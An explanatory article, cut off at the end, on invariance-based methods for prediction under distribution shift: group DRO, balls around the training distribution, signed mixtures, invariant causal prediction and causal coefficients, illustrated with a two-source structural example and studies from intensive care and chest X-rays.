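# Invariance-based robustness to distribution shift, and why it can hold far from the source domains

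## Predicting in a domain that differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a predictive model and the data the model is later used on. Invariance-based methods apply when the training data come from several places, periods or experiments. They use the differences among these sources to work out which relationships between variables stay the same, and rely on those relationships to predict in a new setting. Under suitable assumptions, the methods have a mathematical guarantee that can extend to settings quite unlike any of the sources.

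Intensive care provides an example of the problem. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used the records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. One task was to predict a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. They fitted models to six of the databases and tested them on others, including one from a children's hospital in Zhejiang. The logarithm of creatinine averages −0.38 in the children's hospital but between 0.12 and 0.27 in each of the six training databases, so no mixture of the six has a negative average.

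Such differences have both medical and non-medical causes. Hospitals admit different patients, and they differ in how readily they prescribe a drug and how often they order a laboratory test. They also run different monitoring software, and some barely record variables that others record all the time.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that warn of deterioration in intensive-care patients. Only 84 of the studies tested the model at a hospital that contributed no training data. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above a randomly chosen one who does not (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It fell by 0.037 on average at the new hospital, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases, with individual results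 ranging from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. Two American databases appear in 83% of the validated studies, so the average is weak evidence about a move as large as the one to Zhejiang. Smaller moves also reduce accuracy. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, a benchmark on hospital time series, left out ten hospitals of a single American database one at a time. Prediction error was 8 to 13% higher at the left-out hospital than on the ordinary test set.

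Adding hospitals to the training data does not by itself solve this problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one training system and 1.2% of those from the other, so ranking images by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital system from the image in more than 99.9% of cases, so it could exploit a correlation between hospital system and pneumonia that held only in the training systems. When Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on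 the training systems. When they made the rates differ tenfold, performance improved on the two training systems but not in Indiana.

### Risk, robustness sets and the worst case

A *source domain* is one of the data distributions available for training, such as one hospital database; many papers call it an environment. The *target domain* is the distribution on which somebody will use the predictor, and training includes no data from it. Training with unlabelled target data is a different problem, called domain adaptation. The *risk* of a predictor on a distribution is its expected loss there. The loss here is mostly the squared difference between prediction and outcome, in which case the risk is the mean squared error.

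If the target domain can have any distribution, there is no bound on any predictor's risk there. Given any predictor f and number c, there could be a hospital where the covariates (the variables used for prediction) have the same distribution as in the training data, but the outcome always equals f(X) + c. The squared-error risk of f at that hospital is c², which can be arbitrarily large. The training data provide no evidence against such a hospital, because they come from other hospitals. More data from those hospitals would reduce sampling error, but even knowing every source distribution exactly would not constrain the target.

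Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, say that generalization under distribution shift is impossible without further assumptions about the test distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, explain that a method therefore has to assume that the training and target domains share some statistical property, and that methods differ in which property they assume.

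So one has to say which targets count. The *robustness set* is the set of target distributions against which one wants protection. It is normally much larger than the collection of sources. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries, where the set might contain those ten and every other country in the world. The *worst-case risk* of a predictor is the largest risk it has on any distribution in the set. For a linear predictor bX, with the robustness set written as 𝒫, the *min-max problem* is

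min over b of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − bX)²] ],

where E_P is the expectation under the distribution P. In words: for each candidate b, find the member of the set on which it does worst, and then choose the b whose worst result is least bad. Suppose that one predictor has risk 2 at one hospital and 7 at another, while a second predictor has risk 5 at both. The first is better on average. The second solves the min-max problem.

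Optimizing for the worst case is useful because an average over targets needs a probability for each of them, and often nobody has these probabilities. Someone with a credible model of which hospitals are likely to come up may reasonably aim at the typical one instead. Guarding against the worst case can also reduce accuracy, depending on the set of targets considered. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Anchor regression* that a small set usually leaves the predictor exposed when the data shift, while a set that is too large can make it needlessly conservative, giving up accuracy on ordinary data to guard against shifts that never come.

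Almost everything therefore depends on the choice of 𝒫. One common choice is a ball containing all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, describe such methods as protecting against small to medium perturbations but becoming conservative when the perturbations are large. Another choice is the set of all mixtures of the sources. A third is to model how the data are generated, hold part of that model fixed, and let 𝒫 contain every distribution the model can produce with that part fixed. This approach allows large shifts and does not require the target to overlap with the training data, but it typically needs several sources. Explaining it also requires some terms from causal modelling.

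### Structural causal models and shifts

A *structural causal model* is a list of equations, one for each variable, each stating how that variable arises from its direct causes and noise. The equations are assignments, often written with an arrow because they have a direction that ordinary equations lack. In Y ← X + noise, an outside change to X changes Y, but an outside change to Y does not affect X.

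Some of the variables may be missing from the data. Londschien and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. This effect should be much the same in every hospital. But clinicians give the drugs to severely ill patients, so vasopressor use is also associated with higher mortality. This association depends on who gets the drug, and it can change whenever a hospital changes its treatment policy. Severity of illness is a *hidden confounder*, an unobserved variable that affects both the covariates and the outcome. A regression of mortality on drug use can pick up the association, which improves its predictions for patients from the same hospital.

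Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues work with a linear version of such a model. Write X for the covariates, Y for the outcome and H for the hidden variables. In the source domains,

(X, Y, H) = B·(X, Y, H) + ε + M·A.

The matrix B holds the strengths of the causal effects among the variables, and ε is noise. A is the *anchor variable*, an observed variable, such as a domain label, that drives the differences between the sources and is not affected by any of the other variables. The matrix M holds the strengths of A's direct effects on X, Y and H. A zero in M means that A has no direct effect on the corresponding variable.

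Rothenhäusler and colleagues get a target domain by replacing the term M·A with another vector v. This is a *shift intervention*, an outside change that adds an amount to one or more variables and then propagates through the equations. The matrix B and the distribution of the noise stay the same, and together they form the *invariant mechanism*. Domains differ only in v, which has a direction (which variables it shifts, and in what proportion) and a size.

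With a hidden confounder, a shift of this kind generally changes both the distribution of X and the best prediction of Y for a given value of X, as Kostin and colleagues stress. The assumption of covariate shift, that only the distribution of X changes, therefore usually doesn't hold. A small example shows why the best prediction changes.

### An example with two source domains

The example comes from Rothenhäusler and colleagues. The anchor variable A is −1 or +1 with equal probability. H, eX and eY are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1, and

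X ← A + H + eX

Y ← X + 2H + eY.

The two values of A are the two source domains. The predictor receives X but not H, and has to predict Y. As a loose analogy, X could be the dose of a drug, H the severity of the illness, and A a difference in prescribing policy between two hospitals.

In the target domain, a fixed number t replaces A. Since Y contains X, a shift of t in X propagates to Y and moves it by t as well. A shift of t in H would move X by t and Y by 3t, but for now only X is shifted directly.

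What is the error of the predictor bX in a domain with shift t? Substituting the equation for Y gives

Y − bX = (1 − b)X + 2H + eY,

and substituting X = t + H + eX gives

Y − bX = (1 − b)t + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)eX + eY.

The first term is a constant. The other three are independent, with mean 0, so in the expected square their cross terms vanish and only their variances remain. The mean squared error is

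(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

Only the first of these terms depends on the domain. It grows with the square of the shift, at a rate that depends on b, and it is zero when b equals the coefficient of X in the equation for Y, which is 1.

Both sources have t² = 1, so the error is the same in each of them, namely 2(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + 1. Ordinary least squares chooses the b that makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4(b − 1) = 2(3 − b), hence b = 5/3. The error on the sources is then 8/9 + 16/9 + 1 = 11/3, or about 3.67. (Over the two sources together X and Y both have mean zero, so adding an intercept would change nothing.)

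The excess of 5/3 over 1 comes from the hidden confounder H. A high X tends to occur with a high H, which also raises Y directly through the term 2H. Over the pooled sources, X has variance 3 and covariance 2 with 2H, so each unit of X goes with an extra 2/3 of a unit of Y. As long as H accounts for its usual share of the variation in X, including this extra amount improves the prediction.

The least-squares predictor, b = 5/3, has error (4/9)t² + 29/9, which grows from 3.22 at t = 0 to 7.22 at t = 3 and 47.67 at t = 10. At t = 10, X is around 10 because an outside influence has shifted it, and H is no higher than in the other domains. The predictor still adds the extra two thirds of X, so it predicts 16.67 on average when the true average of Y is 10.

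The example is not a case of covariate shift, because the best prediction of Y from a given value of X differs between domains. In a domain with shift t, the best prediction from X = x is 2x − t. This is 2x + 1 and 2x − 1 in the two sources, and 2x − 10 in the target, where t = 10. The predictions differ even though the coefficients in the equations are the same in every domain.

The target at t = 10 is remote by most standards. Its average X lies more than six standard deviations above the average in the nearer source, at +1. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that source, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is 33.75. Two other domains have the same divergence from that source. In both, X has the same distribution as in the source, but Y is 14.2 higher in one and 14.2 lower in the other. A predictor that receives only X cannot tell these two domains apart,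 so its mean squared error is above 200 in at least one of them. Any guarantee that covers every domain within a divergence of 33.75 must therefore allow an error above 200, which is much worse than the 47.67 that least squares already has at t = 10.

Distance does not distinguish between the kinds of change in these domains, but the structural equations do. At t = 10, an outside change has moved X and the equation for Y still holds, whereas in the other two domains something has moved Y directly. If we could rule out direct changes to Y, we might be able to say a lot about changes to X, however large. Which assumptions, then, allow a guarantee at t = 10 when the sources lie at −1 and +1?

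## Robustness to mixtures of the source domains

The simplest assumption is that the target domain is a mixture of the source domains. It requires very little, not even structural equations, but it gives no guarantee at t = 10.

Write P₁, …, Pₘ for the source distributions. A mixture has the form

Q = q₁P₁ + … + qₘPₘ, with every weight qₑ ≥ 0 and q₁ + … + qₘ = 1.

Under the mixture Q, a patient comes from hospital e with probability qₑ and is drawn at random from that hospital's patients. The *convex hull of the sources* is the set of all such mixtures. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, chooses the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk over this set.

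The hull contains infinitely many distributions, but one only has to check the sources. Risk is an expectation, and an expectation under a mixture is the weighted average of the expectations under its parts. If Rₑ(f) is the risk of the predictor f on source e, then

R_Q(f) = q₁R₁(f) + … + qₘRₘ(f) ≤ maxₑ Rₑ(f).

The risk on a mixture of sources is a weighted average of the risks on the individual sources, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest when the mixture puts all its weight on the worst source. So the worst risk over all mixtures equals the worst risk on a single source, and group DRO amounts to solving min over f of maxₑ Rₑ(f).

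The proof holds for any predictor and any loss, including a predictor fitted by another method. If a hospital chain knows its model's error at each of its hospitals, the largest of those errors bounds the model's error on any mixture of the hospitals' patient populations.

### What a mixture can and cannot be

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of known groups, and these changes can be large. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, mostly matching the bird to its habitat. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network trained to minimize the average loss classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. A target containing only waterbirds on land is still a mixture of the four groups,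 though these images make up about 1% of the training data.

This example also shows how important the choice of groups is. Sagawa and colleagues formed one group for each combination of bird and background because they expected a network to rely on the background. The training data need group labels, but the predictor can be used without them.

The guarantee applies to the true risks, which can only be estimated from the training data. A large network can fit every training example, so its training loss is close to zero in all groups and the min-max objective can barely be reduced further. On a task of recognizing hair colour in photographs of celebrities, Sagawa and colleagues found the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%, with and without group DRO. With a much stronger penalty on the network's weights, which prevented a perfect fit, worst-group test accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO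 and 37.8% with ordinary training.

The mean of a mixture is a weighted average of the source means, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. A domain with a mean outside that range cannot be a mixture of the sources. The children's hospital in Zhejiang is such a domain, so it lies outside the hull of the six training databases.

A target domain can also lie between the sources without being a mixture of them. In the example with source domains at t = −1 and t = +1, X has mean 0 and variance 2 in the target domain at t = 0. The only mixture of the sources in which X has mean 0 weights them equally, and X has variance 3 in that mixture because the two sources have different means.

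In this example, the predictor bX has the same error in both sources for every b, so it also has that error on every mixture of them. The worst-case error over the mixtures therefore equals the average error, and group DRO returns the least-squares answer, b = 5/3, with an error of 3.67 on every mixture. As with least squares, adding an intercept would not change the result.

At t = 10 this predictor has an error of 47.67, thirteen times as large. The guarantee still holds, because it does not cover this target. But the example shows that equal errors in the sources are not a reliable sign of robustness, since this predictor's errors there are exactly equal and it still relies on the hidden confounder.

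### Balls around the training distribution

Another way to cover distributions beyond the sources is to use a ball around the training distribution P₀, the set of all P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ. D could be the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. A small ball is a sensible protection against sampling error, since the true distribution is probably close to the observed one.

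Distant targets are a problem because a ball large enough to contain one also contains every other distribution at that distance. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a ball large enough to contain the target at t = 10 allowed an error above 200.

The Wasserstein distance is not much better. All domains in the example have the same covariance matrix, so going from t = 1 to t = 10 moves the distribution by 9 in X and by 9 in Y. The quadratic Wasserstein distance is then √(81 + 81), or about 12.7. A ball of that radius also contains two domains where X is distributed as in the source, one with Y 12.7 higher and the other with Y 12.7 lower. A predictor that receives only X has an error of at least 165 in one of them, with 162 from the displacement and 3 from the variance of Y given X. With more covariates there are more such irrelevant directions, and the ball extends equally far along all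 of them. Sagawa and colleagues prefer mixtures of groups because balls can produce overly pessimistic models, fitted to implausible distributions.

One could shrink the ball by holding the distribution of Y given X fixed and letting only the distribution of X vary. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, describe this as common when there is only one source. In the example, this smaller ball excludes the target at any radius, because the distribution of Y given X changes.

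With several sources, one could instead require the target to be close to each of them, so that it lies in the intersection of Wasserstein balls around the sources. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses such intersections for decisions made without data from the target, such as how much of a new coffee product to stock. The intersection is smaller than each ball, but one has to choose a radius for every source, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of sources. The intersection also would not remove the problem in the example. The target at t = 10 is 12.7 away from one source and 15.6 from the other, and balls large enough to include it would also include the two domains with a displaced Y.

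Li and colleagues also criticize the convex hull because the sources determine it completely, leaving no way to adjust how conservative it is. They instead treat the sources and the target as independent draws from one unknown distribution over distributions. They use the sources to estimate a set where such draws fall, with one parameter controlling its size. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and applies to another draw from the same distribution. That seems reasonable for another coffee product in a familiar range, but it is less helpful when there is reason to think the target, such as a new hospital, is unlike the sources.

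### Signed mixtures

The formula for the risk of a mixture still makes sense when some weights are negative. Krueger and colleagues use this fact to enlarge the hull. Their weights still sum to one, but each may go down to a limit λ, which can be below zero. The worst case then gives weight λ to every source except the worst one, which gets the remaining 1 − (m − 1)λ. The resulting objective, called minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), is

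(1 − mλ) maxₑ Rₑ(f) + λ Σₑ Rₑ(f).

If a predictor has risks 2 and 4 on two sources and λ = −1, the weights are −1 and 2, and the objective is 2·4 − 2 = 6, which extends the line from 2 to 4 by one more step. A second predictor with risk 5 on both sources has an objective of 5, so MM-REx selects it, while group DRO selects the first, whose worst risk is 4. As λ goes to minus infinity, the penalty on any difference between the source risks grows without bound, and only predictors with equal risks remain. For practical use, Krueger and colleagues recommend a simpler variant, V-REx, which minimizes the sum of the source risks plus a multiple of their variance.

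*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) places these methods in one family, according to the smallest weight a source may have. With m sources, a minimum of 1/m makes all weights equal, which is ordinary regression on equally large sources. A minimum of zero gives group DRO, and a negative minimum gives MM-REx. The paper also explains why penalizing the spread of the risks has a similar effect to allowing negative weights. If the weights stay within a given distance of equal weights, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the weighted risk by the mean of the source risks plus a constant times their standard deviation. The weighted risk can reach this bound if the weights are allowed to be negative enough.

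Signed weights can add real domains that lie outside the hull. Suppose two hospitals differ only in the share of patients with pneumonia, which is 34.2% at one and 1.2% at the other, as in the X-ray data of Zech and colleagues. Weights of 1.48 and −0.48 describe a hospital where half the patients have pneumonia. This is a genuine distribution, and MM-REx protects against it once λ is −0.48 or lower. But weights of 4 and −3 would give a pneumonia rate of 133%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and call the results quasiprobability distributions. The bound still covers every genuine distribution in the enlarged set, but the predictor may lose accuracy because the bound also covers impossible ones.

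In the two-source example, allowing negative weights does not improve robustness. The error of bX depends on the domain only through the average of A², which is 1 in both sources. With weights w and 1 − w, the average is w·1 + (1 − w)·1 = 1, whatever the sign or size of w. Every signed mixture therefore has the same risk as the sources, so MM-REx returns b = 5/3 for every λ, and V-REx returns the same b for every penalty.

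Signed weights can move the mean of X as far as one likes. Weights of 5.5 and −4.5, for example, give X a mean of 10, as in the target. But the average of A² is still 1 while the square of its mean is 100, so A would have a variance of −99, which is impossible for any real distribution. If the sources had been at t = 0 and t = 1, their risks would have differed, and signed weights could have raised the average of A² to any level. Under the linear structural model, the resulting risk of bX would then be that of a real, shifted domain.

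Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can reveal the causal coefficients, which are those of the covariates in the equation for Y. Their theorem assumes a linear model in which all the causes of Y are observed, and it requires interventions that set each covariate to three different fixed values. Two values are not enough because equality of risks is a quadratic equation in the value, which can have two solutions. The example has a hidden confounder and a different kind of intervention, but the same problem arises because −1 and +1 have the same square. With a third source at t = 2, equal risks would require b = 1.

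### Unequal noise, hidden variables and regret

Comparing risks across sources can also mislead when the outcome is noisier in some sources than in others. Suppose the outcome has a noise variance of 9 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B. No predictor can have a risk below 9 at A, so a predictor that is best for A solves the min-max problem even if its risk at B is 8, where 1 was possible. Requiring exactly equal risks would be worse, because the risk at B would then have to be at least 9 too. Krueger and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise that no model could remove.

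Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, compare the sources' risk gradients instead. They also allow mixtures with negative weights, down to −η. They show that the worst risk over these mixtures is at most the average source risk plus two terms that grow with η. One term depends on how much the gradient of the risk with respect to the predictor's parameters differs between sources, and the other on how much the mean of Y² differs. Their method therefore minimizes the average risk plus a penalty on the variance of the gradients. Noise that adds a constant to a source's risk does not change the gradient, so a noisy hospital does not dominate the penalty.

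The extra protection depends on what varies among the sources. Bellot and van der Schaar give an example in which a variable has mean 0 in one source and mean 1 in another. Signed weights then allow any mean from −η to 1 + η (the paper prints the upper end as η). If both means were equal, no choice of weights would change the mean. The variation may be in a hidden variable or in the outcome itself, as long as it is already present among the sources. Bellot and van der Schaar say that the method does not generally protect against "unsuspected events".

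For the predictor bX in the two-source example, the gradient is the same in both sources because it depends on t only through t². The penalty is therefore zero, and the answer is again 5/3. If the predictor also has an intercept, the gradient with respect to the intercept, evaluated at zero, is −2(1 − b)t. This has opposite signs in the two sources unless b = 1, so a large penalty moves b towards 1, where the error no longer depends on the shift. The improvement comes from comparing the average prediction errors in the two sources, which the mean squared errors do not contain. It does not come from covering more mixtures, since the worst risk over signed mixtures is still lowest at b = 5/3.

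Another way to handle unequal noise is to subtract it from the risk. The *regret* of a predictor on a distribution is its risk minus the smallest risk that any predictor in the chosen class could have there. The predictor that is best for hospital A has regret 0 at A and, if the class also contains the best predictor for B, regret 7 at B. Minimizing the larger regret therefore leads to a compromise. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove that the convex-hull result also holds for regret. A predictor's risk is linear in the mixing weights, while the smallest achievable risk is a minimum of linear functions and hence concave. Their difference, the regret, is therefore convex, and a convex function on the hull, like a linear one, takes its largest value at one of the sources.

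### Averaging regression functions or covariance matrices

Freni and colleagues also state a stronger guarantee for the case where the covariates have the same distribution in every domain. Let fₑ(x) be the average outcome at covariate value x in source e. The guarantee covers every domain whose regression function is a weighted average Σqₑfₑ, with non-negative weights qₑ that sum to one. If the noise variance is also the same in every domain, the risk of a predictor f in such a domain is that variance plus the average of (Σqₑfₑ(X) − f(X))². Because the square is convex, this average cannot exceed the largest of the source averages of (fₑ(X) − f(X))², so the worst domain is again a source.

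This set is larger than the hull. In a mixture of two hospitals, some patients follow one regression function and some follow the other. The larger set also includes a hospital where all patients follow a function halfway between those two functions. If the noise varies across domains, the result still holds for regret but can fail for the mean squared error, because a new domain could be noisier than all the sources.

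The condition on the covariates fails in the two-source example, where X has mean −1 in one source and +1 in the other. This failure can lead to large errors. The two regression functions are 2x + 1 and 2x − 1, and their midpoint is 2x. If a domain had this midpoint as its regression function and an X centred at 100, the predictor (5/3)X would be off by about 33 there. The target at t = 10 is excluded for a second reason. Weighted averages of the two source functions have the form 2x + c, with c between −1 and 1, but the target's regression function has c = −10.

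*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) averages covariance matrices instead. It studies principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes many variables by a few directions that retain as much of the variance as possible. For data with mean zero, the variance along a direction is linear in the covariance matrix. The paper can therefore prove a guarantee for every zero-mean distribution whose covariance matrix is a weighted average of the source matrices, whatever its shape otherwise. In one example, two sources are equally common. Along three axes, the first source has variances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the second has variances of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Ordinary PCA with one direction picks the first axis and retains none of the second source's variance. The worst-case solution lies between the first and third axes and retains 36% of the variance in both sources,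 and therefore in every weighted average of the two matrices.

Their theorem does not cover regression, but the same reasoning applies to the predictor bX, whose mean squared error is

E[Y²] − 2b·E[XY] + b²·E[X²].

The error depends only on the averages E[X²], E[XY] and E[Y²], and it is linear in them. A guarantee for the sources therefore extends to any distribution whose three averages are a weighted average of the sources' values. In the two-source example, both sources have the values 3, 5 and 12, so any weighted average of them is also 3, 5 and 12. The target at t = 10 has 102, 104 and 111. The extension therefore adds distributions with other shapes, but no domain with a larger shift.

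### When mixtures are enough

The plain hull can still be a reasonable choice, because it needs no causal model. Freni and colleagues assume neither a causal structure nor any set of covariates with a stable relation to the outcome. Hospitals may differ in their patients, their prescribing habits, their hidden variables and even in how the outcome comes about. If one hospital defines kidney failure differently from the rest, the equation for Y changes between the sources, and a guarantee that relies on a constant equation no longer applies. The bound for mixtures still holds, because its proof makes no assumptions about where the source distributions came from.

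The bound is also easy to estimate: measure the error on fresh data from each source and take the largest. But source data alone cannot be used to establish that the target will be a mixture of the sources. A mixture is plausible when a hospital chain expects referrals to shift from one of its sites to another, or when a rare group of patients becomes common. It is much less plausible for a new hospital in another country.

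Even if we know how the source domains arose, we don't use that knowledge when we form their convex hull. In the two-source example, this means we don't use the fact that the equation for Y never changes.

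## Robustness from a causal mechanism that does not change

In the two-source example, the equation Y ← X + 2H + eY holds in every domain. Subtracting X from both sides gives

Y − X = 2H + eY.

The shift t does not appear on the right-hand side, so the errors of the predictor with b = 1 have the same distribution at every t. The predictor's mean squared error is therefore 4 + 1 = 5 even at t = 10, where least squares has a mean squared error of 47.67.

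Bühlmann traces this idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognized in 1943 that the relationship between an outcome and its causes stays the same when an outside change alters the causes. For a long time, people used the idea only to conclude from known causes that a relationship would be stable. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed this by looking for relationships that stay the same across several sources and using them to infer which variables are causes.

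### Invariant causal prediction

Their method, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), assumes that for some set S* of the covariates,

Y = μ + γ·X_S* + ε

in every source. The intercept μ and the coefficients γ are the same throughout. The noise ε has the same distribution in every source and is independent of the covariates in S*. The covariates themselves can have any distribution, and the user does not need to know which of them differ between the sources, or why. If there are no hidden confounders and no outside change acts directly on Y, the direct causes of Y form such a set.

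A second small example shows how the method finds the causes. Suppose we want to predict a patient's arterial blood pressure Y from the dose X₁ of a vasopressor and the reading X₂ of an arm cuff. Two hospitals differ in their dosing policy A, which is −1 in one and +1 in the other. Leaving severity of illness aside, let

X₁ ← A + e₁

Y ← X₁ + eY

X₂ ← Y + e₂,

where the three noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The dose is a cause of blood pressure, while the cuff reading is an effect of it.

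ICP tests every subset of the covariates, including the empty one, to see whether it satisfies the assumption. A simple version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals (the differences between outcome and prediction) across the sources. With unlimited data, the four subsets here give the following results:

- The empty set fails, because the mean of Y is −1 in one hospital and +1 in the other.
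- The cuff reading alone fails. Among patients with reading x, the mean of Y is (2x − 1)/3 in one hospital and (2x + 1)/3 in the other.
- The dose alone passes.
- The dose and the cuff reading together pass as well. The mean of Y is (x₁ + x₂)/2 in both hospitals.

ICP then keeps only the covariates that belong to every subset that passed. Here that leaves the dose, which is the correct answer.

Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, ICP selects nothing outside S*, where α is the significance level of the tests. The set S* satisfies the assumption, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test does not reject S*, then S* is one of the subsets that ICP intersects, so the intersection cannot contain anything outside it. The guarantee holds no matter how little the sources differ. But ICP may miss causes, and with only one source it cannot identify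 any, because the empty set satisfies the assumption trivially.

ICP can be very conservative in practice. Peters and colleagues applied it to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 samples from strains with one gene deleted. According to Bühlmann, ICP found only eight significant effects, but six of them were true strong effects of deleting a gene.

In the two-source example with the hidden confounder, ICP identifies no causes of Y. It rejects the empty set because the mean of Y differs between the sources, and it rejects X because the mean of Y given X also differs. X does cause Y, and the predictor with b = 1 has the same error everywhere, but ICP tests for a stricter kind of invariance than equal error.

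### Four kinds of invariance

Several different things can stay the same across domains, and the two-source example separates them.

| What stays the same | When it does so in the two-source example |
|---|---|
| The distribution of Y given X | Never |
| The mean of Y given X | Never |
| The distribution of the residual Y − bX | Only for b = 1 |
| The risk of the predictor bX | For every b |

At b = 1 the residual is 2H + eY. Its distribution is the same in every domain, but it is correlated with X because H also contributes to X. ICP does not allow such a correlation. When X is high for its domain, H is probably high too, and what counts as high depends on t. So the mean of Y given X changes between domains, even though the distribution of the residual does not.

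Equal risks are a much weaker condition, since the risk is only the average squared residual.

The mean of Y given X can be invariant even when the full distribution of Y given X is not. For example, if two hospitals have the same regression function but one has noisier outcomes, the residuals and the risk differ between them. Bühlmann notes that regression coefficients can be stable when the residual distribution is not, or the other way round, and suggests testing only the part that one expects to be stable.

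Protection against shifts depends mainly on the residual, Y − bX. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, the residual has the same distribution under all shifts in the directions in which A acts, however large, if and only if it is uncorrelated with A. In the two-source example, the covariance of A with the residual is 1 − b, which is zero only at b = 1. Two sources at −1 and +1 are therefore enough to find the predictor that works at t = 10.

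### The worst-case theorem

A predictor can have the same error in every domain without having the smallest worst-case error. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that an invariant predictor can have both properties. They assume that the distribution of Y given the covariates in some set S* is the same in all sources, and that Y is a linear function of these covariates plus independent noise. Their robustness set contains essentially every distribution that has the same distribution of Y given X_S*, whatever the distribution of the covariates. The regression of Y on X_S*, which gives every covariate outside S* a coefficient of zero, has the smallest worst-case error over the robustness set.

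The regression on S* has the same error, the noise variance σ², in every domain in the robustness set. The set also includes domains where the covariates outside S* are noise independent of all other variables. In such a domain, the mean of Y given X_S* is the best possible prediction, so no predictor has an error below σ². Every predictor therefore has a worst-case risk of at least σ², and the regression on S* attains this bound. If S* consists of the direct causes of Y, the vector of causal coefficients minimizes the worst-case risk.

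This argument does not rule out other solutions with the same worst-case risk. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) cite a result by Nicolai Meinshausen that rules them out in the linear case, provided that the robustness set contains interventions of any strength on all variables except Y. They extend the result to nonlinear functions, using interventions that replace each covariate's equation with a constant. Suppose that Y = f(X) + noise, and that a predictor g differs from f at some point a. Under an intervention that sets the covariates to a, the error of g is (f(a) − g(a))² plus the noise variance, while the error of f is only the noise variance, so f is the only solution.

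The same calculation works with a hidden confounder, because setting X to a constant cuts its link with H. In the two-source example, setting X to a gives Y = a + 2H + eY, so the predictor bX has error (1 − b)²a² + 5. For any b other than 1, the error grows without limit as a moves away from zero. A shift intervention leaves the link between H and X in place, but the same conclusion holds because the error contains the term (1 − b)²t².

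*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) studies nonlinear models with hidden confounders. It separates the question of which predictor solves the min-max problem from whether that predictor can be determined from the sources. If interventions move the covariates outside the range of the training data, a nonlinear f cannot be determined there without strong assumptions about its shape, such as that it continues as a straight line.

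### What unlimited protection costs

In the two-source example, the causal coefficient has an error of 5 on the sources, 36% more than the 3.67 of least squares, but its error stays at 5 however large the shift in X. The least-squares error equals 5 at t = ±2, so least squares is better for smaller shifts and the causal coefficient is better for larger ones.

The causal coefficient predicts less well on the sources because it leaves out the information X contains about H. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, give the difference between the least-squares and causal coefficients as Cov(X)⁻¹Cov(X, H)δ, where δ is the direct effect of H on Y. In the example, this difference is the 2/3 found earlier.

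They also show that the difference becomes small when a hidden confounder affects many covariates. Suppose there are 100 covariates, each equal to H plus its own noise of variance 1, and δ is still 2. Least squares adds only 2/101, or about 0.02, to each causal coefficient. If an outside change moves one covariate by 10, the prediction is off by about 0.2 on average. But if the change moves all 100 covariates by 10, the small excesses add up and the prediction is off by 19.8. Having many covariates therefore makes least squares more robust to a change in one of them, but not to a change that affects them all in the way H does.

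Ignoring an unstable covariate protects against the worst case, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show that it can also reduce the average error, which matters if the worst case is rare. In their example, Y depends on an invariant set of covariates, and a further covariate is Z = cY + noise, where each domain draws its own c at random. If c averages zero across domains, or varies enough between them, the regression on the invariant set has a lower expected error in a new domain than a regression that pools the sources and uses Z. If a laboratory value's relationship to the outcome varies greatly between hospitals, leaving it out can therefore be better even for someone who cares only about average error.

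### When the premises fail

The theorem for causal coefficients makes three assumptions, each of which can fail: the equation for Y stays the same, no outside change acts on the hidden confounders, and outside changes can move every covariate by any amount.

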